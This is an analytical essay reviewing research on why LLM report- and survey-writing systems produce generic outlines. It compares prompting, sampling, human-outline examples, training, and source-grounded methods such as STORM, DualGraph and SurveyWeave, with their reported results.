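A model can follow each of these rules and still plan the same section. The outputs in this table are invented but plausible.

| Rule in the prompt | What the model could return | Would it fit wind turbines? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Challenges | Yes |
| Don't use the heading "Challenges" | Obstacles ahead | Yes |
| Write headings as questions | What obstacles does desalination face? | Yes, with the name changed |
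| Write headings as claims | Desalination still faces serious obstacles | Yes, with the name changed |
| State what the section will establish | That several obstacles limit wider adoption | Yes |
| State something that would be false of wind turbines | Recovering more of the seawater as fresh water raises the minimum energy needed | No |

Banning a word removes the word and leaves the slot. A longer list of banned words only sends the model further into the thesaurus.

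Asking for claims at least makes an empty section easier to spot. "Challenges" looks like a normal heading, but nobody would bother to dispute the claim "Desalination still faces serious obstacles". The last rule goes further by putting the substitution test in the prompt.

The rule is also risky because a model that has only the name of the topic can satisfy it by making something up, and the writer will then look for evidence to support the invention. A question is safer when nobody has read the sources yet. For example, "How much does higher recovery add to the energy bill?" gives the writer a subject but leaves the answer open.

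Telling a model that its outlines are all alike, or asking it not to be generic, is probably too weak an instruction to rely on. The evidence comes from experiments on random choice, which are only a distant analogy, since planning a report is a very different task and nobody wants a random outline. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tried a series of corrective prompts, but the models still couldn't sample correctly. One prompt described the skew in the model's past answers, for example that it had picked the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. Another explained mode collapse (returning the same few answers over and over) and told the model to counteract it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that wording influenced a model's bias in coin flips but didn't reliably remove it.

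In a system with several stages, a ban also has to cover all of them. The outline prompt in *DeepSurvey* (2026), another survey-writing system, requires a conclusion and a section on future work, so a developer would have to delete that line first. In *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow*, a step after planning adds standard parts such as "Introduction" and "Future Directions", so a ban in the planning prompt would not keep them out.

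### Giving every section a job

Nomad, the system that Jia and colleagues built to explore document collections, comes closest to requiring a statement of what each section will establish. Before Nomad outlines a report, one agent investigates a hypothesis and another checks the findings. The outline prompt then includes the full record of that work, with the contents of the cited documents.

The model chooses the number and order of the sections, and must give each one a type from a list of nine: text, table, chart, bullet points, numbered list, categorisation, measurement, recommendation or timeline. It also writes the report's main argument and notes on how each section advances it, which the paper calls throughlines.

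The published example argues that hiring more health and care workers would create jobs, help women and young people, and move employment towards work that is hard to automate.

| Type | Heading |
|---|---|
| Text | The Automation-Inequality Nexus and the Care-Economy Solution |
| Table | Consolidated Evidence for a Triple Dividend |
| Chart | Automation Exposure by Sector: Where Health and Care Stand |
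| Measurement | Quantified Impact Scenario: Meeting the 11 Million Gap by 2030 |
| Recommendation | Stakeholder-Specific Policy Recommendations |
| Timeline | Timeline to 2030: Sequencing Investment and Reforms |

If the subject changes to a public programme of home insulation, the first, third and fourth headings no longer fit, but the other three still do. "Stakeholder-Specific Policy Recommendations" is a very generic heading despite the word "specific". The sequence, from problem and evidence to recommendations and a timetable, is standard for a policy brief.

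The list of types may encourage this, since two of the nine are recommendations and timelines. The scoring could too, because the quality judge rates every section for "actionability". It adds points for recommendations that someone could implement directly and deducts points from a section that "remains entirely theoretical or descriptive", such as an explanation of how a membrane works.

The outline included a chart section meant to show health and social work near the low-risk end of a comparison of sectors. The writing stage dropped this section for lack of figures, which Jia and colleagues present as proof that the outline guides the report without forcing unsupported content into it.

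The paper describes the option to decline only for charts. The measurement section in the same outline was to estimate how far care jobs would cushion the fall in labour's share of income, although the checking agent had already noted that this effect was an inference and needed separate modelling. A later citation check can remove unsupported sentences, but it can't show that the section shouldn't exist. Extending the option to every section would take one more line in the prompt, such as an instruction to drop any section for which the research has no specific finding.

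Jia and colleagues give two reasons for the fixed list of types. Known types display properly on web pages and in PDFs, and they spare users structures that might be unfamiliar or hard to follow. Jia and colleagues report no test of the second reason on readers. That reason also concerns form, so a report can keep familiar tables and timelines and still have new headings.

The benefit of the throughlines is unknown. Jia and colleagues swapped the models that explore and check, and removed the step that generates hypotheses, but they did not change the outline step. Across repeated runs, the titles and summaries of Nomad's reports were about 1.8 to 2.6 times as varied as those of GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, and 3 to 5 times as varied as those of OpenAI's o3-deep-research. But Nomad is designed to investigate a different topic each time, so these results are weak evidence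 about its outlines.

Within a single report, Nomad's sections repeated each other more than those of either competing system, even though Nomad states the purpose of each section and shows the writer everything written so far. Jia and colleagues list this repetition as a weakness to fix.

### Asking for several outlines at once

Another approach puts no conditions on the headings and asks for more than one answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from the idea that raters prefer familiar text, even when a less typical answer is equally good. In their model, the rating of an answer is

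$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the model gave it before any training on ratings, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters reward typicality for its own sake.

The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to give the more typical answer a higher overall helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 (±0.07) depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. Predictable text may also be clearer, in which case the raters were partly rewarding clarity.

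Training on such ratings turns the original probabilities into

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how closely the trained model must stay to the original. Among equally useful answers the second factor cancels, and what remains is the original probability raised to a power above 1.

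Headings show what that does. Take again the case in which "Background" follows the introduction in 20% of human surveys, while 40 specific headings follow it in 2% each. If $\gamma$ is 2, "Background" has a weight of 0.2², or 0.04, and the specific headings together have 40 × 0.02², or 0.016. The trained model would choose "Background" 71% of the time. With $\gamma$ at 3, the figure would be 96%. Raters could prevent this by valuing specific headings more, but with $\gamma$ at 2 their preference would have to multiply the weight of those headings by ten just to restore the original 20%. (The values of $\gamma$ are invented. The measured $\alpha$ doesn't yield one directly, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from probabilities per token, not from those of whole answers.)

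The explanation doesn't hold for every model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that raters prefer typical text, but reports that on some datasets, some models' answers vary more than the target they should match.

The remedy is to prompt the model for five stories about a bear, each with a probability, instead of one story. The prompt can also require every probability to be below 0.10, to push the model towards less usual answers. The reasoning is that a model trained to favour typical answers will return the most typical story when asked for one, but something close to the spread of stories it originally learned when asked for a distribution. For example, when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to name US states with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large training corpus. When asked directly for a state, it kept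 naming California and Texas.

In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the diversity that the model had before training on ratings. More capable models gained more. Zhang and colleagues also found that quality drops if the user asks for too many answers at once, and they asked for five in the joke task.

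They tested poems, stories, jokes, simulated dialogue, open-ended questions, synthetic training data and random numbers, and also checked factual accuracy and safety. They did not test outlines. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

A more basic reason not to carry the results over to outlines is that the method makes answers to one prompt differ from each other, whereas the complaint about outlines is that they stay the same from one topic to the next. A model could offer five quite different outlines for desalination and then the same five for beekeeping. A low probability doesn't make an outline good either, since an outline may be unlikely because it is useless. The method can give the user several outlines to choose from, but this helps only if the user, or a later stage, can identify the better one.

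The probabilities may not be necessary either. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), simply asking for all the answers did about as well as Verbalized Sampling, or better. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A small Llama model scored 92.4% and 89.3%. In creative writing, however, Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling beat a request for a plain list. An outline is more like a story than a list of facts, but either prompt is a reasonable place to start.

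### Human outlines as examples

If a model writes poor outlines from instructions alone, a developer can show it good ones. For *SurveyForge*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected about 600,000 computer-science papers and 20,000 review articles. They extracted the headings from the reviews automatically and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet clean them up.

Their system retrieves papers on a topic and the outlines of possibly related reviews, and a model writes the top-level headings from both. The system then repeats the search for each heading and writes the subheadings. The subheading prompt instructs the model to use the human outlines only for their logical structure, style and academic phrasing, and to keep the result "original and specifically tailored" to the topic and section.

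Model judges scored outlines on ten topics, with ten attempts at each. The new system scored 86.85 out of 100 when it ran on Claude 3 Haiku and 86.62 on GPT-4o mini. AutoSurvey, which has no human outlines to work from, scored 82.18 on Claude 3 Haiku and 83.10 on GPT-4o mini. Human outlines scored 87.62. Twenty experts with doctorates preferred the new system's outlines to AutoSurvey's 74% of the time.

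A smaller test varied the source of the examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Outline score |
|---|---|
| None (AutoSurvey) | 81.78 |
| Outlines of randomly chosen surveys | 84.58 |
| Outlines of related surveys | 86.67 |

Outlines on unrelated subjects account for 2.80 of the 4.89 points gained. They can't have contributed any knowledge of the topic, but they do contain what Yan and colleagues describe as common patterns in survey writing. The first row is a different system, so some of those 2.80 points may come from other changes. Even so, a good part of the improvement seems to be that the generated outlines look more like those of a survey.

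That is unsurprising given the scoring criteria, which award up to 30 points for avoiding duplicate topics, 30 for balance between sections, 20 for a clear hierarchy and 20 for logical order, but none for headings that fit the subject. The experts used the same written criteria as the model judges, so their agreement with the judges isn't evidence that the headings fit the subject.

The sample outlines for a survey of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition model, are generic in a way the scores don't measure. With the topic's name removed, the new system's top-level headings are introduction, architectures, training and optimisation, applications, interpretability and explainability, efficiency and scalability, and conclusion. All seven would also fit a survey of graph neural networks, which process networks of connected data points rather than images. AutoSurvey's top-level headings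 for vision transformers are no more specific.

At the second level, AutoSurvey's outline is unexpectedly the more specific of the two. It has subsections called "SpectFormer" and "FcaFormer", each named after a single model. These headings easily pass the substitution test, but they are bad headings because a reader who doesn't already know the models can't tell from them how the models relate to the rest of the field. The new system groups such work under headings like "Hybrid Vision Transformer Architectures", which are less specific but more useful.

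It also drops AutoSurvey's closing chapter, "Future Trends and Challenges", but the same stock topics now appear in three subsections, "Addressing Challenges in Vision Transformer Training", "Emerging Trends in Vision Transformer Training" and "Challenges and Opportunities in Interpretability". The drafting prompt adds more of this material by instructing the model to end each subsection with future directions, whatever its heading.

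A longer sample outline, on models that handle images as well as text, has nine chapters, including "Applications and Use Cases", "Ethical Considerations and Societal Impacts", "Future Directions and Emerging Trends" and "Conclusion". Only the chapter on combining different kinds of data would look out of place in a survey of graph neural networks, so the outline is not "specifically tailored" to its topic.

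### Human outlines as training data

In *Meow*, Ma, Shan and colleagues (2025) say that template-based systems produce rigid outlines. They trained a small model to write the whole outline in one step, given a topic and the titles and abstracts of the papers to cover.

They found 23,829 surveys among about 3.15 million papers on three preprint sites, covering the main academic disciplines, and filtered them for well-organised headings and complete references. They removed acknowledgements and appendices but kept introductions and conclusions. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, then wrote reasoning for the training examples, grouping the references into themes and working from those themes to the human outline.

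Training had two stages. Fine-tuning taught the model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce the reasoning and the outlines. Reinforcement learning then had it write several outlines for each topic and made the better-scoring ones more likely. Most of the information in that score comes from

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn one outline into the other}}{\text{number of headings in the larger outline}}$$

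If the larger outline has 30 headings and matching the human outline takes 12 edits, the score is 0.6. The rest of the reward depends only on whether the output has the right format.

Ma and colleagues say that this stage aligns the model with people only at the level of structure. If the edits concern only the shape of the tree, "Challenges" gets the same reward as "How membranes foul" in the same position. This kind of reinforcement learning can teach a model how many subheadings to use and where to put them, but it gives the model no incentive to make them specific.

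A model judge scored outlines for 100 recent surveys on five criteria worth ten points each. The table leaves out two criteria and two of the models.

| Outlines by | Conventional framework | Space in proportion to importance | Concise titles, not too broad | Total out of 50 | Distance from human outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 7.80 | 7.21 | 8.29 | 37.23 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.26 | 4.17 | 8.95 | 34.88 | 0.46 |
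| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.01 | 5.68 | 8.72 | 36.43 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 4.97 | 3.71 | 4.62 | 21.42 | 0.59 |
| After fine-tuning | 7.79 | 6.75 | 8.11 | 35.10 | 0.43 |
| After both stages | 8.01 | 6.46 | 8.61 | 36.79 | 0.39 |

The first column gives higher scores to outlines that follow conventional frameworks, such as introduction, methods, results and discussion. Several models score higher than the human authors, but this is weak evidence that models stick to stock structures more than people do, because the differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error. On a second test set of 13 surveys the order reverses, with human authors at 8.11 and the fully trained model at 7.71.

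Models also score higher than people in the third column, but that criterion covers both whether titles are concise and whether they avoid being too broad. A generic title like "Challenges" is very concise, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the models' titles are more specific.

The middle column shows how well an outline gives important topics more room, as human authors do. DeepSeek-V3 does this badly, and the stock desalination outline, with its six equal sections, fails on proportion as well as wording. Fine-tuning on human outlines raised Qwen's score from 3.71 to 6.75, close to the human level, so models can apparently learn proportion from human plans. Reinforcement learning then lowered this score slightly, although it improved the total and brought the structure closer to the human one.

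### Whether the stock sections come along

Neither Yan and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues counted stock headings before and after their systems learned from human outlines. The sample outlines from *SurveyForge* and the older experiment by Zhu and colleagues both suggest that such systems learn the stock sections too. In the older experiment, the trained models used more template words than the human outlines they learned from.

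A developer could delete the stock headings from the 20,000 stored outlines before the system retrieves any, and check whether the new outlines still contain them. In training, the reward could weight each matched heading by its rarity, for instance by the natural logarithm of the total number of outlines divided by the number that contain the heading. In a collection of 20,000, a heading found in 19,000 outlines would have a weight of 0.05, and one found in 20 would have a weight of 6.9. A model would then get almost no reward for matching "Introduction". Rare headings include bad ones like "FcaFormer", so the reward would also need to measure structure.

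These collections also consist entirely of academic surveys, so someone who wants a plain explanation of desalination would get an outline organized like a literature review. A user can avoid this by pasting in one good outline of the right genre, preferably on a distant subject. If the example is about desalination and has no stock headings, a model planning a report on beekeeping can't reuse the headings word for word and has to find its own equivalents. It may instead plan a section such as "Where the honey goes" by copying a heading's pattern and changing only the subject.

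## Building the outline from sources and questions

A prompt or a sample outline can show a model what a good heading looks like, but it can't supply facts about the subject. To write the heading "How membranes foul", a model needs the information that desalination membranes foul. Its training data may well include that, because people have written about desalination for decades. The data will include much less about last month's bridge collapse or a firm with 40 employees, so "Background" and "Impact" are about the only headings the model can write without risking a mistake.

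A grounded outline is one that a system builds after reading sources. If a source explains that higher recovery makes the brine saltier, a heading can name that trade-off. This also helps with drafting, because the section under that heading has at least one source to draw on, whereas a section under a generic heading such as "Future directions" may have none.

### Interviews before headings

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, an early system of this kind that later papers still use for comparison. STORM researches a topic by asking questions before it finalizes the outline.

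The model first lists related topics, and the system fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. The model uses these to invent up to five editors, each with a particular interest, and the system adds one who covers basic facts. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, an editor who thinks like an event planner might ask about transport and the budget, while a general reader probably wouldn't.

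Each of the six invented editors then interviews an invented expert, asking at most five questions, for a total of at most 30. The model plays both parts. To answer as the expert, it turns the question into web searches, a filter removes sites that Wikipedia's guidelines treat as unreliable, and the model answers from the remaining pages. Later questions can build on earlier answers, so an editor can ask about something that nobody had mentioned when the interview began.

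The model writes the outline in two steps. It first drafts one from the topic's name alone, which Shao and colleagues say usually gives "a general but organized framework". *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests STORM and other systems, also describes this draft as coming purely from the model's memory. The model then receives the draft and the interviews, with a prompt to make the outline "more comprehensive".

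STORM starts from a stock outline and adds to it, and the prompt doesn't ask the model to remove headings that would suit any topic. The invented editors are also partly based on a template, because they come from the tables of contents of similar articles.

A sample article on Taylor Hawkins, the Foo Fighters' drummer, has sections called "Early Life and Background", "Career", "Musical Style and Influences", "Personal Life", "Legacy and Impact", "Discography", "Collaborations and Guest Appearances" and "Tragic Passing". All eight would fit another rock drummer who died young. The headings specific to Hawkins are the subheadings under "Discography", which name his side project and its albums. Readers of a biography expect most of the main headings, so this is a minor criticism, but reading the sources evidently didn't change those headings.

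### What reading added

Shao and colleagues tested STORM on 100 Wikipedia articles that people had created or heavily edited after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't simply recall them. They scored the outlines on soft heading recall, which can give a stock outline a very high score, and on entity recall. Entity recall is the share of names (of people, places, organisations and so on) in the human article's headings that also appear in the outline.

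| Method | Soft recall, GPT-3.5 | Entity recall, GPT-3.5 | Soft recall, GPT-4 | Entity recall, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic name only | 80.23 | 32.39 | 87.66 | 34.78 |
| One search on the topic | 73.59 | 33.85 | 89.55 | 42.38 |
| Second search, using the first outline's headings | 74.40 | 33.85 | 91.36 | 43.53 |
| STORM | 86.26 | 40.52 | 92.73 | 45.91 |
| STORM without the invented editors' interests | 84.49 | 40.12 | 92.39 | 42.70 |
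| STORM with all questions written at once | 77.97 | 31.98 | 88.75 | 39.30 |

Entity recall is the more useful column here, because a generic heading like "Challenges" contains no names and so can't raise it. With GPT-4 writing the outline, entity recall rose by 11 points from the first row to STORM, and a single search accounts for about two-thirds of that gain. STORM's remaining lead over the search methods was not statistically significant. With GPT-3.5, the single search barely raised entity recall and lowered soft recall. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model's difficulty handling unorganised search results. Current models are far stronger than either, so most of the benefit today might come from reading anything relevant, but a comparison of two models from 2023 is weak evidence for that.

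The version of STORM in the last row asked the same number of questions but wrote them all before seeing any answers. It found about 40 different sources per topic, compared with 100 for the full system, and its entity recall was lower than a single plain search achieved with either model. Questions written from the topic's name seem to have the same weakness as headings written from it. The invented editors' interests mattered less. Without them, the system found only 54 sources, but entity recall fell by just 0.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 3.2 with GPT-4.

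Entity recall still measures specificity only roughly. The heading "Where the brine goes" is specific but contains no name, so it would add nothing to the score, while an outline that listed every desalination company might score well.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors also judged finished articles on 20 topics, with two editors for each topic. They compared STORM with a simpler system that outlines from one search and then searches again for each section, and preferred STORM's article in 26 of 40 comparisons. They rated STORM's organisation 4.00 on a seven-point scale, against 3.25 for the simpler system. Of the five qualities they rated, only organisation showed a statistically significant difference, and the editors agreed with each other only weakly about it (0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Both systems outlined from sources, so the comparison is better evidence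 about how to read sources for an outline than about whether to read them.

Their complaints show how reading sources can harm an article. Seven of the ten found STORM's writing emotional or not neutral, and one counted the word "significant" 17 times in an article on Lahaina, Hawaii. Shao and colleagues mainly blame the promotional tone of the web pages, though the model may also tend to write this way. Another 11 complaints were about loosely related material, such as a long digression about the band KISS in an article on an Australian football final. Five comments were about the sections themselves, including one that there were "too many headers". A system that is prompted to be more comprehensive and has 100 sources to draw on will tend to include everything it finds.

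When the model wrote directly from the interviews, with no outline, the article included 7.4% of the names in the human article, compared with 14.1% for the full system. The paper reports that every measure got worse without the outline, but in its own results the organisation score rose slightly, from 4.82 to 4.87 out of 5. Some of the drop in names may be due to length, because a model writing an article in one go usually writes less.

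### Outlining without the draft from memory

Later systems changed several parts of this procedure. The outline prompt in *Multimodal DeepResearcher* (2025), which generates reports with charts, includes the research stage's findings but no earlier draft. It calls for four to six sections with little overlap and rules out an introduction or conclusion. The prompt also contains sample reports, so the model could still take a frame from them.

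*Wyvern* summarises its sources, has a model write several outlines from the summaries, and merges the most informative parts of each. The stated aim of writing several is to cover as much of the topic as possible. In *AgentDisCo* (2026), the model writes its outline from search results that the system has sorted under key points of the user's question. It also receives the previous round's outline and a critic's suggestions. Sorting the results this way is a sensible way to keep the KISS digression out, if the key points are specific.

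None of this guarantees a specific outline. SurveyG reads a whole citation graph and still keeps its fixed sections, because its prompt requires them.

### Outlining from hundreds of papers

STORM's interviews reduce what the model has to read to a set of short answers. That doesn't suit a literature review, which is supposed to take account of every paper. Wang and colleagues designed LLM×MapReduce-V2 for this case. They argue that searching for passages that match a query can miss important material that doesn't resemble the query.

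The system sorts the papers into groups. A model drafts an outline from each group and merges the drafts. The model then writes a digest of each paper, following the outline's notes on what to extract, and suggests changes to the outline. A paper that doesn't fit the existing headings can therefore lead to a new one.

With hundreds of papers there are hundreds of suggestions, some of them contradictory. The system combines them within each group, then repeatedly picks a few of the combined suggestions at random and merges those. The better the outline would be with a suggestion, the likelier the system is to pick it:

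$$p_i = \frac{H(S + \Delta S_i)}{\sum_j H(S + \Delta S_j)}$$

$S$ is the current outline, $\Delta S_i$ is a suggested change and $H$ is the score of the changed outline. If three suggestions would give outlines with scores of 8, 7 and 5, their chances of being picked are 40%, 35% and 25%. Weak suggestions therefore have a reasonable chance early on, but only the best suggestion from the last round changes the outline. Three rounds of general revision follow.

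Wang and colleagues call $H$ the outline's information entropy. Real entropy would be an excellent defence against stock outlines. In information theory, it measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of outline $i$. A system that returned the same outline for every topic would have an entropy of zero, and one that chose evenly among four outlines would have 2 bits. But the system estimates $H$ by asking a model to score one outline's headings and notes out of ten, which can't measure variety across topics.

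In the same tests that counted repeated claims, LLM×MapReduce-V2 cited 95.8% of the supplied papers and AutoSurvey cited 51.7%. A much simpler method, in which the model outlines once from the abstracts and then writes the whole survey, cited 65.1%. But the simpler method scored highest for structure, with 98.95 out of 100, compared with 95.00 for LLM×MapReduce-V2 and 86.00 for AutoSurvey.

The revision therefore helped the system use its sources, but there is no sign that it gave the survey a better structure than a quick look at the abstracts did. This comparison is a little unfair to the longer surveys, because the structure score rewards logical order and smooth transitions, which are easier to achieve in a short text. By the system's own score, outlines were best after seven rounds of merging and three of general revision, and got worse with more. Wang and colleagues suspect that too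 much revision moves the outline away from its sources.

The test also left out the hardest part of grounding, which is choosing the papers. Human authors had already done this, and a good selection contains a lot of information about how to divide a subject.

### A separate map of what is known

A system that finds its own sources needs a way to detect missing information. Many use the outline for this, searching for more on any section that lacks evidence. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Tale of Two Graphs* that headings are too sparse to reveal these gaps. Their example is a report comparing three investors, Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. An outline with a section on Duan's "Core Principles" looks complete even if the system has never checked whether he cares about opportunity cost, meaning what an investor gives up by not choosing the best alternative.

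The DualGraph system keeps a map of its knowledge alongside the outline. The points on the map are the main subjects (here the three investors) and concepts such as opportunity cost. A link between two points records a relation that a source supports. If the map contains opportunity cost but doesn't link it to Duan, the system can search for a connection.

DualGraph starts with an outline from memory and uses it for the first searches. After each round it updates both the outline and the map, and looks for two kinds of gap. Some links exist but have little evidence, and the system ranks these by

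$$\text{score} = \frac{1 + \text{importance} + \text{bridging}}{1 + \text{number of sources}}$$

Importance is 1 if both ends of the link are main subjects and 0.5 if only one is. Bridging ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the two ends have many links to other parts of the map. A link between Buffett and a concept, with a bridging value of 0.5 and one source, scores 2/2, or 1. With four sources it would score 2/5, or 0.4, and the system would look at links with higher scores first.

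The system also looks for likely links that don't exist yet. It searches for concepts close in meaning to a main subject, groups of concepts that often connect, and well-connected concepts in groups that don't often connect. In the desalination example, one source might link recovery to brine and another might link membrane pressure to energy use. A search for the missing connection between the two groups could find the trade-off between saltier brine and higher energy use, which a search for "Challenges" probably would not.

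A model chooses among the proposed gaps and writes the search queries. In the investor report, the next version of the outline had a new heading, "Opportunity Cost as a Decision Filter", with a source attached.

Shi and colleagues compared DualGraph with a version that had no map, starting both from the same outline and search results. A model judge preferred the outlines made with the map in 53.3% of comparisons after one round and 76.2% after five. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, the map raised report quality scores from 49.18 to 51.50 with GPT-4.1, and from 51.17 to 53.08 with GPT-5. *WebWeaver* (2025), which plans its searches from an outline alone, scored 45.20 with GPT-4.1, so DualGraph would keep more than half of its lead over it without the map.

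The map also led to more reading. On 20 of the tasks, DualGraph used about 2.5 million tokens per report, and the version without a map used 1.8 million. Maintaining the map took only 224,000 of DualGraph's tokens, while over half of the difference went on searching and reading web pages. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from reading more. But the map's design also seems to matter. When Shi and colleagues replaced it with a map built by LightRAG, a tool for looking up facts, the outlines were clearly worse, because the new map's links were too fine-grained to help much in finding gaps.

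The investor example also shows that little of this research reaches the top of an outline. The draft from memory opened with "Introduction" and gave Duan sections called "Background and Influences" and "Core Principles". All three headings remained after two rounds of research, though they were generic enough to fit a report on three architects. The findings appeared below them as new subheadings and notes, such as one on Duan's "Do Not Do" list. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the lower levels of survey outlines held most of the knowledge of the subject.

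DualGraph's prompts encourage the pattern. The one for the first outline specifies sections on "background, key dimensions, evidence, implications, etc." The one for building the map requires general concepts and describes a concept that "cannot apply in other contexts" as "likely too specific". General concepts suit a map, because a concept that appears in only one source won't connect anything. But a heading that uses the map's vocabulary will be more general than the evidence behind it.

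### How a grounded outline can still be generic

Reading only helps if the pages contain something specific, and vague queries tend to bring up general pages. A second search can repeat the problem if its queries are the headings produced from the first. In the STORM tests, searching again with the outline's own headings raised entity recall by 1.2 points for GPT-4 and not at all for GPT-3.5. To avoid this, DualGraph's query prompt tells the model to skip headings such as "Introduction", avoid words like "overview", and combine a concept with a setting and an outcome. From the investor outline, the model produced "how Warren Buffett calculates intrinsic value in practice", which is a much better query than the heading "Core Principles".

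The sources may also follow a template. If a model reads ten reviews of desalination and each has a section on challenges and another on prospects, the reviews are good evidence that a text on desalination should have both. The Wikipedia editors' complaints suggest that tone passes from sources to articles, and section plans could pass the same way, but the STORM study didn't test that. Primary sources, such as a plant's operating records or a report on a membrane experiment, would reduce the risk. They may have stock headings too, but most of their content is about one case. A developer could also remove the headings from sources before the model writes the outline, so that it has to group the findings itself.

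The larger problem is that outlines score higher on most of the measures when they cover more. A generic outline with the headings "History", "Economics", "Environmental impact", "Regulation" and "Future prospects" covers much of almost any technology.

| System | What the study measured in outlines | Closest it came to specificity |
|---|---|---|
| STORM | Similarity to human headings | Names shared with human headings |
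| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | A model's score for informative headings and notes | Distinct claims, in the finished text only |
| DualGraph | A model's scores for insight, depth, breadth and support | Part of the insight score |

DualGraph's judge uses criteria much like those in *WebWeaver*, and its insight score also rewards going beyond templates. The breadth criterion, however, rewards suitable coverage of history, regulation, economics, ethics, social effects, risks and implementation, which is close to a template. The map's biggest advantage was on a third criterion, support, which depends on the sources attached to an outline and not on its headings. Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSurvey-Bench* also rewards breadth, giving its top mark for guiding the writer only to outlines that address "all aspects of the topic".

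Reading probably makes outlines more specific, at least in their subheadings. The rise in entity recall and the changes in the investor outline are evidence for this. It is unclear how much reading changes the main headings. STORM could help answer that with little extra work, because it produces one outline before using its research and another afterwards. A researcher could run it on the same 100 topics with a current model and compare how often headings recur across topics in both sets of outlines and in the human articles.

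## Comparing candidate outlines and revising them while writing

Reading sources seems to change an outline's subheadings more than its main headings. A system might get better main headings by writing several outlines of the same subject and choosing one, or by revising the outline when drafting exposes a fault. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey-writing system that does both.

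SurveyWeave has three agents, each a separate run of a model with its own instructions and working notes. One manages the papers, one the outline and one the text, and they can send each other questions and requests for changes. All three run on GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model than those in most of the studies above.

### Three outlines for one subject

For an average survey, SurveyWeave collects about 1,190 papers on the topic itself. A model tags each paper with up to three technical concepts and writes a short definition of each tag. The system then groups tags with similar definitions into at most 200 clusters, names each cluster after its most common tag, and counts the papers in it.

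The clusters show the planner how much material there is on each concept. For desalination, "membrane fouling" might have 300 papers and "brine disposal" 80. "Challenges" and "Future directions" probably wouldn't appear, because they aren't technical concepts.

The outline agent also works from two reports, one drawn from the web and one from earlier surveys. Each describes the central concepts, the key mechanisms and the disputed boundaries between sub-areas. This seems a better use of earlier surveys than putting their headings in the prompt, as SurveyForge does, because a report on mechanisms can provide knowledge of the subject without the stock sections.

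From all this the agent sketches three outlines, each of which organises the field along a single dimension, such as method or successive generations of a technique. These invented outlines for desalination show what that could look like:

| Organised by | Headings | What it makes clear | What it obscures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the water | Intake and pretreatment; Crossing the membrane; Where the brine goes | How a plant works | Why saltier brine goes with higher energy use |
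| Cause of cost | Power for the pumps; Fouling and cleaning; Getting rid of the brine | Why the water costs what it does | Whether water diffuses through the membrane or flows through pores |
| Generation of membrane | Cellulose acetate; Polyamide; Newer materials | How the technology improved | The brine, which every generation produces |

Requiring a model to choose one dimension makes a stock outline slightly harder to produce, because "Background", "Applications" and "Challenges" don't lie along any dimension of desalination. But the model could still choose "aspect" for every technology and give each one technical, economic, environmental and social sections.

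Another run of the model compares the three sketches and notes what each makes clear and what it obscures. The outline agent then chooses one dimension, also considering the overall structure, whether the order is easy to follow, and how evenly the papers spread across the sections. It borrows useful parts of the other two sketches and compares alternative structures and depths for the result. Finally, it gets one review from a fresh run of the model and another from the paper agent.

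None of these criteria measures whether the headings would suit another subject. If all three sketches were generic, comparing them could just yield the best organised one. Asking what an outline obscures might help, since a generic outline obscures nearly everything particular to its subject, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### A rule for thin sections

SurveyWeave has a rule for deciding when a section has too little material. For each section, the paper agent picks 3 to 10 papers from the 30 best candidates. The section counts as thin if fewer than about three of these papers address its scope directly, or if the papers can't support a comparison planned for the section. For a thin section, the agent looks further down the ranking, as far as the 90th paper. If the section is still thin, the outline agent cuts it, merges it with another, narrows it or keeps it short.

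The rule is more likely to catch an overambitious specific heading than a stock one. Suppose an outline has a section comparing how four cleaning chemicals affect polyamide membranes, but only two papers tested more than one chemical. The outline agent would have to narrow the section or merge it into a broader one, perhaps "Cleaning membranes". A section called "Challenges" would pass, because hundreds of desalination papers discuss some challenge. So the rule keeps out unsupported sections, but it may also make an outline slightly more general.

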